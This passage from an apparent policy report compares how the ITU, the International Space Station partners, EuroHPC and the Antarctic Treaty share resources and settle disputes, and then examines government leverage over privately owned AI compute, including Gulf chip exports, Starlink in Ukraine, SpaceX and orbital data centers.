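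The sharpest dispute is over how constellations in lower orbits must protect geostationary satellites from interference. In several bands they have to do so regardless of who filed first. Limits dating from 2000 cap the combined radio energy that each constellation may send toward a geostationary system's antennas. In *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, written for a Washington think tank, Kane and Scherer (2026) argue that the limits are stricter than necessary and keep constellations from using frequencies productively. They openly want rules that help American companies, which are among the leading operators in low orbits. The United States plans to promote its own, looser sharing rules internationally.

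Looser limits could give far more people fast satellite internet. But the planned allotments are geostationary too, and some are in the same bands. If a country has never used its allotment, the allotment might lose value before the country can afford a satellite. The members could avoid this by relaxing the limits only where the constellation operator agrees to adapt once a satellite using an allotment starts working. They may not do so at the 2027 conference in Shanghai, because the 2023 conference asked for technical studies of the limits but decided that the studies should have no regulatory consequences there.

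Members will also discuss frequencies for the Moon. According to the ITU (2026), its highest conference passed its first resolution on lunar exploration in Doha on November 26, 2026, strengthening the organization's role in communications on and around the Moon. Hardly anyone uses lunar frequencies yet, so setting some aside for latecomers would be much easier now than after the first bases are operating.

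## How shared facilities divide time and settle disputes

States that share a space station or a supercomputer must keep deciding who uses it and for how long. The partners in the International Space Station agreed on fixed shares before they built it. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, has scientists rank applications for computing time. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty, who manage a continent rather than a shared facility, make decisions by consensus.

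### A space station in national pieces

The partners in the International Space Station own it in parts. The United States, Russia, Japan and a group of European governments each own the modules they provided, and Canada owns a robotic arm. Under the partners' 1998 agreement, printed in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), each partner registers its own modules and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals anywhere on board. The United States and Japan therefore both have a claim to apply their law when an American works in the Japanese laboratory.

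The partners settled many of these overlaps in advance. For patent purposes, an invention made in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan, whoever the inventor is. If an American damaged that laboratory, the United States would have the first right to prosecute, though Japan could ask for talks. Japan could prosecute the American if, within 90 days, the United States either agreed or failed to promise to put the case to its own prosecutors.

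The partners also waived most claims against each other for damage. If the Canadian arm accidentally knocked a European experiment loose, Europe would bear the loss. This is hard on the experiment's owner, but it prevents lawsuits between the governments over such accidents.

### Shares of space, power and time

The percentages are in NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding*, an agreement between the American and European space agencies:

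| Partner | American laboratories | European laboratory | Japanese laboratory | Power and research crew time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 76.6% |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 51% | 12.8% |
| Europe | 0 | 51% | 0 | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Russia is not part of this division. It keeps all of its own laboratory space and the power its modules supply. When the station has a crew of seven, Russia gets the working time of three, and the other partners share the time of the remaining four. The last column covers only the time left after the crew has maintained the station, so Europe gets 83 of every 1,000 hours available for research.

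Europe gave up almost half of its laboratory on the International Space Station because the laboratory depends on the United States for electricity and other services. Canada has no laboratory, but it received a small share of the space in every other partner's laboratories except Russia's because its robotic arm helped to assemble the station.

A partner that needs more than its share can buy or barter for the extra. The partners prefer barter, which lets each government spend its money on its own industry. ESA, for example, supplied two of the station's connecting modules to NASA, which in return launched the European laboratory on a space shuttle.

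Each year, every partner submits a plan for using its share five years ahead. Approval is automatic if the plan stays within that share and does not interfere with another partner's plan. Partners therefore do not have to decide whether, for example, a Japanese crystal experiment deserves electricity more than a European plant experiment, which is a considerable advantage when governments disagree about what good research is.

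The disadvantage is that the shares still reflect a design from the 1990s. The United States later cancelled a four-person living module and a laboratory with a large centrifuge that it had promised in the memorandum, but its share stayed at 76.6%. Countries outside the partnership also have trouble getting access, because they can use a laboratory only if all the partners agree, however good their experiments are.

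### After the invasion of Ukraine

A board of the partners' agencies coordinates use of the International Space Station and tries to reach consensus. If it cannot do so in time, the NASA chair may decide. The United States still has less power than its majority gave it in Intelsat, because the chair cannot settle issues that are mainly political. A partner that objects to a decision can also refuse to carry it out on its own modules while the governments talk. No court has final authority over disputes, and they go to arbitration only if the partners concerned agree.

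Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 severely strained these rules. Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia, and Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, publicly asked who would keep the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. In July, after the European Space Agency ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover, he told the Russian crew to stop using a European robotic arm mounted on a Russian module. President Putin replaced him within days, and on July 21 a Russian and an Italian did a spacewalk together to work on the arm.

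On July 26 the new head of Roscosmos announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024. Three days later his agency met with the others on the coordination board. They discussed research, operations and what should follow the station, according to NASA's *Multilateral Coordination Board Joint Statement*. Russia never gave the one year's written notice required to withdraw, and in 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028.

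NASA and Roscosmos even made a new barter deal that July. Americans would fly on Russian capsules and Russians on American ones, so that each side would always have somebody on board who could run its part of the station. The first exchanges took place that autumn.

The engineering probably contributed more to this than the agreement did. Russian engines and cargo ships help keep the station in orbit, while American solar panels supply part of the Russian segment's electricity. Neither side could easily run its half alone, and each had crew on board. Members of a joint computing center would not depend on each other in this way unless its designers arranged it, for instance by dividing the encrypted weights of an AI model among the members, as MacAskill proposes.

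The 1998 agreement on the International Space Station has no end date. Each partner's duties depend on funding from its parliament, so the station will end through a series of separate budget decisions. The United States, Japan, Canada and the European partners have committed to take part until 2030, and Russia until 2028. In 2024 NASA gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million for a vehicle to push the station down into a remote part of the ocean. At the time, NASA planned to do this in early 2031.

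Ending the International Space Station is surely a political question, so the NASA chair could not impose that decision on the other partners. But NASA would not need to, because the station could hardly continue if the United States stopped paying. The smaller partners also have no guaranteed place on whatever replaces it, because their percentage shares apply only to this station and NASA plans to rent room on commercial ones afterward.

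Canada has the least freedom to leave the space station partnership. If it withdraws, it must make sure that the United States can keep using the robotic arm, and hand over any spare parts, drawings and software the United States requests. The two countries would then negotiate compensation. A joint AI project might want a similar rule for any member that supplies an essential part, though a country would be wise to agree on compensation before joining.

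### EuroHPC: time in proportion to money

EuroHPC's members buy complete machines and had procured twelve supercomputers by February 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). JU stands for Joint Undertaking, the legal form that planners of a "CERN for AI" also recommend. Under EuroHPC's 2021 governing regulation, the European Union contributes up to €3.08 billion, provided the participating states together contribute at least as much. Industry associations and their members add at least €900 million. The EU has since amended the regulation to include AI projects, most recently in January 2026 to allow very large "gigafactories".

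The Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running the most powerful machines, and up to 35% for mid-range ones. The host country, or a group of countries that share the hosting, covers the rest. The Union's share of machine time matches its share of the cost. If it pays half, it gets half the time to award to users across Europe, and the hosts divide the other half among themselves.

Public-sector researchers can use the Union's share for free, as can small companies for their own innovation projects. Most other users have to make what they learn openly available. Companies that want time for ordinary commercial work pay market prices, and together they may use no more than 20% of the Union's share. If the Union has half of a machine with 1,000 equal processors, these companies can use at most 100 of them.

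The limit protects science from being crowded out, but a European AI company therefore could not rely on the Union's share to serve its customers. EuroHPC has tried to buy a separate machine for industry, with private partners paying most of the cost. In November 2026 it published decisions to cancel the tender for one such machine and launch a tender for an industrial supercomputer, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*.

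Voting is more complicated than on the space station. The European Commission, which votes for the Union, holds half of all votes and must cast them as a block. No decision can pass without the Commission's support, but the Commission also needs votes from the states. The states split the other half of the votes in different ways depending on what is being decided.

When the board votes on buying a particular machine, the Commission holds half the votes and the states share the other half in proportion to what they pay for it. A decision needs 75% of all votes. If three countries provide 60%, 25% and 15% of the states' funding, they hold 30%, 12.5% and 7.5% of the votes. The Commission and the largest contributor can then decide together, with 80%. The Commission and the two smaller contributors have only 70%, so they cannot overrule the largest.

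Every participating state has an equal vote on the rules for using the Union's share of machine time, whether or not it paid for a machine, so Malta has as much say as Germany. A decision needs the support of the Commission and at least half of the states. Separating these decisions from purchasing decisions is sensible, because those who pay for a machine control its purchase, while countries that may never host one can influence who gets to use it.

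EuroHPC also has two means of enforcement that the space station lacks. The Commission can reduce or stop the Union's contribution if states fail to pay, and the EU's Court of Justice can decide disputes between EuroHPC and a host over their contract. Both depend on the EU's existing institutions, so a joint center that included the United States or China could not simply copy them.

### Who wins the machine time

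A committee of scientists and engineers ranks proposals for EuroHPC's regular awards by scientific and technical excellence, according to EuroHPC JU. The largest awards have separate tracks for science, industry and public administration, according to the *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call* from LUMI, a supercomputer center in Finland. These awards give access to LUMI's machine and others in Italy, Spain and Germany.

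The waiting times differ greatly. The Czech supercomputing center IT4Innovations lists them in IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*:

| Type of award | Deadlines in 2026 | Decision within | Length of award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development of software | Monthly | 3 weeks | 12 months |
| AI for science and collaborative projects | Six | 1 month | 6 months |
| Regular | Two | 4 months | 12 months |
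| Extreme scale | Two | 6 months | 12 months |

A physicist with a ten-year research program can probably wait six months for an answer, but by then a better model may have made an AI team's proposal pointless. EuroHPC seems to have recognized this problem, since it has a faster route for AI, but even with a decision in one month, teams still have to wait for the next deadline.

Ranking by excellence puts expensive machines to good use, but it favors teams that have used such machines before. An applicant for a large award must show that its software runs well on many processors at once, and the obvious way to do this is to test it on a supercomputer. EuroHPC therefore offers small test allocations of up to three months. According to EuroHPC JU, it received so many proposals for test and software development allocations that it awards both first come, first served. This helps newcomers because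 the amounts are small, the awards expire soon and nobody has to compare reputations, although first-come filing has caused trouble in orbit.

Host countries have a further advantage because their researchers can use the country's guaranteed half of the machine and also compete for the Union's half. If researchers from a country without a machine win 2% of the Union's half, they get 1% of the total. Under the regulation, the board is to monitor how much time goes to each country and can offer extra training, but the regulation sets no minimum for any country. It also bars a country with a large machine from applying to host the next generation for at least five years, which spreads the machines among more countries.

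EuroHPC also offers some of the engineering help that latecomers often lack. By February 2026 it was overseeing 19 AI Factories, which combine AI computing with expert help, and 13 smaller "Antennas" linked to them. They give free support to small companies and startups, but only in Europe and countries associated with its programs.

Some users skip the ranking. EuroHPC can set time aside for projects that the EU considers strategic, and in October 2026 it published a decision supporting such access in 2027 and 2028 for Destination Earth, a project to build a detailed digital model of the planet. The EU can also demand direct access in an emergency or for security and defense. These exceptions are reasonable, but they reduce the time open to competition.

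EuroHPC can change its plans more easily than the space station can. By mid-November it had published nine amendments to its 2026 work program and budget. Frequent changes can also be a sign of poor planning, but EuroHPC could hardly have added AI Factories within a few years if, like the station, it had to keep percentages set in 1998.

### Antarctica: everybody has to agree

The 29 states with consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty may send inspectors to Antarctica and make the treaty's decisions, and each can block any measure. The original signatories have this status permanently. A later member has it only while it does substantial research in Antarctica, such as by running a station or sending an expedition, and all existing consultative members must agree that it qualifies.

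The Antarctic Treaty could not have been agreed without a rule that decisions be made by consensus. Seven of the original signatories claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlap. None of the seven would have wanted to join an organization in which a majority could make rules for land it considered its own.

The drawbacks of consensus are clearest at sea. A related convention, signed in 1980, created a commission that manages fishing around Antarctica, also by consensus. Its members promised to create a network of protected areas by 2012. In 2016, after five years of talks, they agreed on a reserve of about 1.55 million square kilometers in the Ross Sea. To win over the last opponents, they changed its boundaries, allowed some fishing for research and limited the protection to 35 years.

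Russia and China blocked proposals for East Antarctica, the Weddell Sea and the Antarctic Peninsula at successive annual meetings through 2025, usually by asking for more scientific evidence or questioning the need for protection. Both countries fish in the region. The other members, more than nine tenths of the commission, could only try again the next year.

When members decide by consensus and cannot agree, the outcome depends on how they wrote the earlier rule. In 2024, a rule that spread the catch of krill, small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, over several areas expired because members could not agree to renew it. The next year, the fleets were free to concentrate on the best grounds. They reached the overall catch limit for the first time, and the fishery closed early. If the rule had had no expiry date, it would have stayed in force until members agreed to change it.

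Vetoes can block marine reserves, but they also led to the ban on mining. In 1988 the Antarctic Treaty's members agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Australia and France refused to ratify it, which was enough to stop it, and in 1991 the members adopted a ban instead. The ban has no expiry date, so a single member can now keep it in place against the wishes of the rest, at least until 2048, when the procedure for changing it becomes somewhat easier.

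The blocking of new members is harder to defend. Canada and Belarus have both asked for consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty in the 2020s. Belarus has a station in Antarctica, while Canada sends expeditions and works at other countries' stations but has none of its own. Russia and China have blocked Canada, and Ukraine and several Western governments have blocked Belarus, which supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Neither applicant had gained the status by the 2025 meeting in Milan.

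The treaty's members are supposed to judge applicants by their research, but any member can use its veto for other reasons. Canada may reasonably doubt that more expeditions would help. It can still do research and attend meetings, so the immediate harm is small. The greater danger is that states will stop investing in Antarctic science if it no longer earns them a say in decisions.

No country has left the Antarctic Treaty since it took effect in 1961. A government that can block any decision it dislikes has little reason to leave. British and Argentine delegates attended talks on Antarctic minerals in June 1982, the month the Falklands War ended. Russia and Ukraine are both consultative members and still attend the same meetings.

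Nobody has yet found a profitable way to mine Antarctica, so the record doesn't show how the Antarctic Treaty would cope with a valuable industry. Consensus has worked worst in fishing, which does make money, though far less than advanced AI would.

### Rules for a shared computing center

A joint computing center could use fixed shares without keeping them for decades. The station's partners could not easily replace a laboratory once it was in orbit, but a computing center has to replace its chips every few years. Members could set new shares each time they bought chips, much as EuroHPC settles them machine by machine. A country that wanted a larger share could then get one by paying more at the next purchase.

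The members could divide the time in more than one way. In a center with 10,000 chips, they might divide 6,000 according to what each member paid, let scientists award 3,000 to the best proposals, and keep 1,000 for small trials by newcomers. The share based on payment would reassure finance ministries, which could tell their parliaments exactly what they had bought. The trials would give inexperienced teams results to show when they applied for more time. Members would probably argue about the sizes of the three parts, but only once every few years.

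Deciding whether to train a powerful AI model is harder, because the result affects every member, no matter whose chips are used. As with the krill rule, requiring unanimous agreement lets any one member block a decision. A single member can prevent a training run if the requirement applies to starting it, or keep a run going if the requirement applies to stopping it, even when the others think it has become dangerous.

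Permission that expires would avoid both problems. Suppose a run may continue for 90 days at a time and each renewal needs the consent of two thirds of the members. With nine members, any four could stop the run by refusing consent, and a deadlock would stop it too. The length of the period would still matter. If it were a week, a minority could threaten every week to stop the work in order to win concessions on something else, while permission for a year would outlast most training runs.

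## Whether states can direct what companies own

Members of a joint computing center could stop a training run because they would own the chips. Almost everywhere else, a government has to give orders to a company that owns the hardware. That company may be foreign, or the government may depend on it too heavily to risk a dispute. All four positions depend on companies obeying, even joint ownership, because a joint project would still buy its chips and launches from private firms.

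### Who holds the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The estimate compares different chips by their top speed and misses some owners, so it is approximate. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

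Companies that use AI chips often do not own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic 1.2 million. Both companies rent nearly all of their computing power. A government that wanted to stop one of their training runs could therefore order either the developer or the company it rents from to do so.

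Concentration makes regulation easier in one respect, because a rule for five companies would cover more than two thirds of the capacity. But all five are American, so only the United States has authority over their headquarters. Other governments can regulate the companies' local branches and customers.

### A building on home soil

Many governments have tried to gain control by having data centers built at home. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often foreign companies run such centers. In mid-2024 the researchers used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, then checked the news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion. Few projects have public chip counts, so the researchers used reported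 investment as a rough measure of capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic operator | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign operator | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The Chinese row includes Chinese companies' centers in China, which are not foreign-run. American companies were also involved as owners, funders or suppliers. Counting every role, they took part in projects that made up 68% of the total value and 93% of the value of AI projects. Every AI project that disclosed its graphics processors used American designs.

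Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the total. This assumes that none of the unidentified operators is American. If they were American as often as the identified ones, the total would be about 88%. But China publishes little about its data centers, and including them all would lower the figure. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current building boom.

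The US claim rests on the rule that a state has jurisdiction over its own companies abroad as well as over its territory. American and Chinese laws both require companies to hand over certain data wherever they store it. When two governments give an operator conflicting orders, it has to disobey one. The host government can send police to the building, but it may not be able to run the machines without the operator's software and staff.

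A foreign law can affect a customer through its supplier. In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refinery company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services within days. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required this, and Microsoft soon restored the services. Nayara could challenge the cutoff in India's courts, but only after its services had been interrupted.

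Confidential computing prevents a cloud company from reading the data that customers process on its machines. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends it for governments that worry about American providers, but notes that some may find it too expensive. Confidential computing also doesn't stop the provider from switching the machines off. A government could avoid that risk by running its own data center, though it would still need chips. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* concludes that national data centers only shift a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

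### American conditions in the Gulf

In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuous monitoring. The United States could set these conditions because both companies needed its permission to buy the chips, even though it owned neither company and had no inspection treaty with their governments.

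In July 2026, the United States gave up much of this control over the Emirates, in effect replacing conditions on the chips with a condition on who owns them. Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies with operations in the Emirates can now buy advanced chips without a license, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless the US government decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again.

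*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the administration got little in return. The earlier licenses limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centers in the Emirates, and those limits ended with them. No other Middle Eastern country has the same status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Saudi Arabia's Humain nevertheless announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing in October, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

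The United States tightened its rules again on November 19. Chips now need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one, with an exemption for American companies operating there. The November rule restricts how buyers use the chips, and the Emirates' exemption does not override such restrictions, so the rule probably restores some of the limits on Chinese access that the July decision removed.

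These conditions work quickly and do not require a treaty, but Gulf governments have little influence over them. American control is also strongest before the chips leave. Once they are in Abu Dhabi, the United States cannot easily take them back. It can still withhold replacements and newer models, which is a serious threat because chips last about four years.

### Starlink in Ukraine

On February 26, 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, a Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Musk activated it within hours. SpaceX, the United States, Poland and other donors provided terminals, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on them to communicate and to direct drones and artillery.

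Musk confirmed that he refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and that American sanctions barred service there without the US government's approval. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. Three years later SpaceX worked with Ukraine's defense ministry to restrict Starlink to registered terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using the service without permission.

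Other accounts are disputed. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered coverage near Crimea switched off during the attack. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that the coverage had not been on and that Musk had refused to activate it. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk had ordered a shutdown over part of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Reuters also reported that, during talks about a minerals deal in 2025, American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off. Musk denied this.

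Even the undisputed decisions show that a company's owner could influence where an army was able to fight, partly because the US government let him. Musk later said he would have activated the service in Crimea if the US president had ordered it, but no order came. Ukraine could only ask SpaceX to act, although the US government probably had the power to direct it.

Governments responded by buying the service and funding alternatives. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, which gave it agreed terms instead of leaving it to rely on a donor's goodwill. Germany paid for a backup service from the French company Eutelsat, and in 2025 France agreed to raise its stake in Eutelsat to almost 30%. The European Union has ordered its own constellation, IRIS², with about 290 satellites planned for around 2030. Eutelsat's low-orbit network, OneWeb, has about 650 satellites, compared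 with Starlink's more than 11,000, so the alternatives could replace only part of the service.

### SpaceX as landlord, carrier and rival

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. The purchase gave it the Colossus data center in Memphis. SpaceX also owns Starlink, which accounts for about 60% of all satellites in orbit, and it carried out about half of the world's orbital launches in 2025. It holds the American license for Starmind, and Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, its competitors in AI.

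This combination gives SpaceX several ways to disadvantage competitors. It could reserve the best launch dates for its own satellites, charge others more than it charges itself, or learn about a rival's plans from the technical details in a launch contract. It could also decline to renew a rival's lease on chips when it needed them for its own models. A customer could move to another cloud company, but finding tens of thousands of available chips might take months.

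SpaceX has so far been willing to launch satellites for rivals. OneWeb lost access to Russian rockets in March 2022, and within weeks SpaceX agreed to launch OneWeb's satellites. Amazon has also bought SpaceX launches for its rival constellation. But outsiders cannot tell whether the terms are fair, because they cannot see what SpaceX's launch business charges Starlink.

When Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their rocket businesses in 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar problem. It required the new company to treat other makers of government satellites on equal terms and to keep their confidential information from its parent companies. Applying the same conditions to SpaceX, for commercial as well as government satellites, would be a moderate first step. Publishing separate accounts for launch, Starlink and AI would make breaches easier to detect. Splitting up the company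 would remove more of the conflict, but it might also raise launch costs, because Starlink's steady demand helps SpaceX launch rockets often.

The US government would have to be willing to enforce these conditions against a supplier it needs. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk said SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying crews to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and Trump did not carry out his. Neither side had a good alternative, which limited the leverage that the contracts gave either of them.

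### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's planned AI gigafactories would combine private ownership with public access. The original 2025 plan described sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Groups of companies would build and run them, and public bodies would help pay for the computing equipment in return for computing time. Under the amended EuroHPC regulation, the Union can pay up to 17% of the equipment's cost, and participating states must contribute at least as much.

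For a site with €3 billion of equipment, the Union might pay €510 million and the states another €510 million. Together they would cover about a third, and private owners would pay the rest. If governments bought all the equipment themselves, the same public money would buy only about a third as much. Private partners would also have a reason to find customers, which a public laboratory might neglect to do.

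The disadvantage is that governments would control only their own third of the computing time. They could give that third to hospitals or universities, but an ordinary access contract would not let them decide which models the owners train with the rest. The contract could give governments some further control by requiring public consent to a sale of the site, letting the public partners take over operations after a bankruptcy, and giving emergency work priority at an agreed price. Governments should negotiate these terms before construction, while the companies still need public money.

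The sites would probably use American chips, so the United States would keep some influence. In July 2026 its rules still contained a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips, but it had chosen to enforce that requirement only for certain countries and owners. European buyers were benefiting from this limited enforcement, which the United States could change.

### Renting a room in orbit

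The governments that own parts of the International Space Station will become tenants if commercial stations replace it. One candidate is Starlab, a joint venture whose owners include the American company Voyager, Europe's Airbus, Japan's Mitsubishi Corporation and Canada's MDA Space. The owners come from most of the station's current partner countries, but those governments would not have votes.

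On a commercial station registered by the United States, Japan would lose the jurisdiction and guaranteed space it has in its own laboratory, and would have only the rights its contract provided. American patent law would normally treat an invention made on board as made in the United States, even if the inventor was Japanese.

Renting would suit countries outside the partnership better. In June 2025 a private Axiom Space mission took astronauts from India, Poland and Hungary to the International Space Station. Each country could buy a flight without first paying for a module, and a commercial station could sell to such customers without every partner government's agreement.

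NASA would still have more influence than other tenants, because the companies are designing their stations around what it is likely to buy. In 2025 it stopped requiring a permanent crew and asked instead for room for four people on one-month missions. In March 2026 it suggested buying a core module itself, to which companies could attach their own. The United States would then own part of a station again, while its partners would remain customers.

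Europe, Japan and Canada could improve their position by jointly buying time on a company's station. A contract for several years would help the company raise money, so in return they could ask for guaranteed laboratory space, their own rules on inventions and a place on a successor station. They would have much less bargaining power if they waited until the old station had closed.

### What the available tools can do

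License conditions work best when a company has customers or property in the country. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's local accounts to collect fines owed by X, Musk's social network, and ordered internet providers to block X. Starlink refused at first but complied within days, after the telecommunications regulator raised the possibility of revoking its license. Iran had no such leverage. It complained to the ITU that Starlink was operating there without permission, and the ITU's Radio Regulations Board agreed that the service had to stop. Smuggled terminals kept working because the United States did not want to help Iran censor the internet.

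Export controls can reach companies that have no American license or property, as the Gulf cases show, but only a state that controls an essential supply can use them. Any government with money can use purchase contracts, which work well for agreed services but poorly for unexpected demands, especially when the seller has no serious competitor. Ukraine's allies could pay for Starlink, but payment does not by itself oblige the company to cover Crimea.

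A public-service duty can partly fill this gap by requiring a company to serve everyone on reasonable terms or to keep an unprofitable service running. The treaty organization that survived Intelsat's privatization exists to enforce such a duty toward poor countries. A similar rule could stop a cloud company from cutting off a hospital without notice. Such a rule would be harder to apply in wartime, because one government may demand a service that another forbids.

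Governments can also hold a special share, which gives them a veto over certain decisions without paying for a large stake. Britain has one in OneWeb to protect its security interests. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel when a Japanese company bought it in 2025, and reportedly used it that September to keep an Illinois plant operating. For a data center or satellite company, such a share could block a sale or a move abroad. It would help little in daily operations unless the veto also covered decisions to cut off service. Governments usually obtain these shares when they rescue a company or approve its sale, and they are harder to get from a profitable company that needs neither.

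Emergency powers are a state's strongest tool within its borders, but they can fail when a company's production crosses those borders. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from the company's factory in Guangdong, where it packages most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. A government that seized a data center might similarly depend on software updates or spare parts from the owner's country.

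The least intrusive tool is requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and keep records. The United States proposed such a rule in January 2024, which would also have required reports when foreigners trained large AI models, but did not complete it before the administration changed a year later. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the November 2026 rule requires data centers to check their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. Most cloud companies already know whom they bill, so the extra cost should be small.

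A developer could still go undetected in customer records by using several shell companies or dividing its work among several providers. If a rule applied to anyone renting 10,000 chips, a developer could rent 4,000 from each of three providers and stay below the limit with each. An authority could detect this only by comparing the providers' records, which would require the providers to report ownership in the same way. Inspectors would also need power meters and reruns to find out what the chips did, because the records show only who rented them.

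### The owners' reply

Companies object that they built most of this capacity with private money and that governments could not have built it as quickly. The scale of their spending supports this objection. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts compute spending by America's largest technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Even the lower figure is roughly 20 times the three-year budget of the proposed European AI laboratory.

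Governments as well as private investors fund space companies. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in 2024 that the company had about $22 billion in government contracts. NASA also helped pay for its early rockets and capsules. A state that pays for development can reasonably ask for reliable service and fair treatment of competitors in return. It has a weaker claim on a data center that a company financed itself, although the company may still need public land, power lines and protection.

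The owners also warn that heavy duties would drive investment abroad or stop it. Richardson and colleagues found that 12% of the projects they studied had suffered delays, cancellations or other major setbacks, most often because of political or regulatory problems or a lack of resources. In the Netherlands, environmental rules repeatedly delayed projects. So regulation can slow construction, though some of the delayed projects may have deserved closer scrutiny.

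But the kind of duty matters more than the number. The same Carnegie Endowment paper that estimates the industry's spending also models the returns on data centers, and finds that they depend much more on how soon the centers are running than on energy prices or tax breaks. If a company has already bought chips that last four years, a six-month wait for a permit wastes an eighth of their working life, while keeping customer records wastes almost none. A government could therefore ask a lot of data center owners without losing many of them, provided it set the conditions early and answered applications quickly.

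## Whether computing in orbit escapes control

Governments can set conditions for data centers partly because they can physically reach them. If an owner refuses to comply, officials can enter the building or order the utility to cut the power. They can't do either to a satellite, so a company that moves its computers into orbit might also move them out of a government's reach. This is mostly a problem for the 2030s, because very little computing happens in orbit today.

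### What has flown

In 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, the first chip in orbit of the kind used in large AI data centers. Investors have since put another $250 million into the company at a valuation of $2.3 billion, according to Jewett's *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (2026). Kepler's ten satellites carry about 40 smaller Nvidia processors.

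China has two constellations built for computing. Tiansuan, led by the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, has 16 satellites and seven ground stations. It recently began regular experimental service and has had more than 100 users, according to Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026). The state-backed Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body constellation in 2025, and one of Alibaba's language models has run on them.

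The Chinese plans are much larger. *China targets new space-based computing network* (Ling, 2026) gives targets of 300 satellites for Tiansuan and 1,000 for Three-Body. A third network, Xingshu, would have about 1,000 satellites and rent out computing by the hour. Yicai Global's *China Unveils New Space Computing Network Project in Hefei* reports that a state-backed company with $223 million in capital started work in November on a fourth network, which will use Chinese-designed chips.

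These projects mainly process data that satellites collect, so that only the results have to be sent to the ground. A satellite that spots a forest fire can send a short warning instead of thousands of images. Such processing is useful even with a few chips, and it also has military uses. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, links Three-Body to China's military and intelligence strategy.

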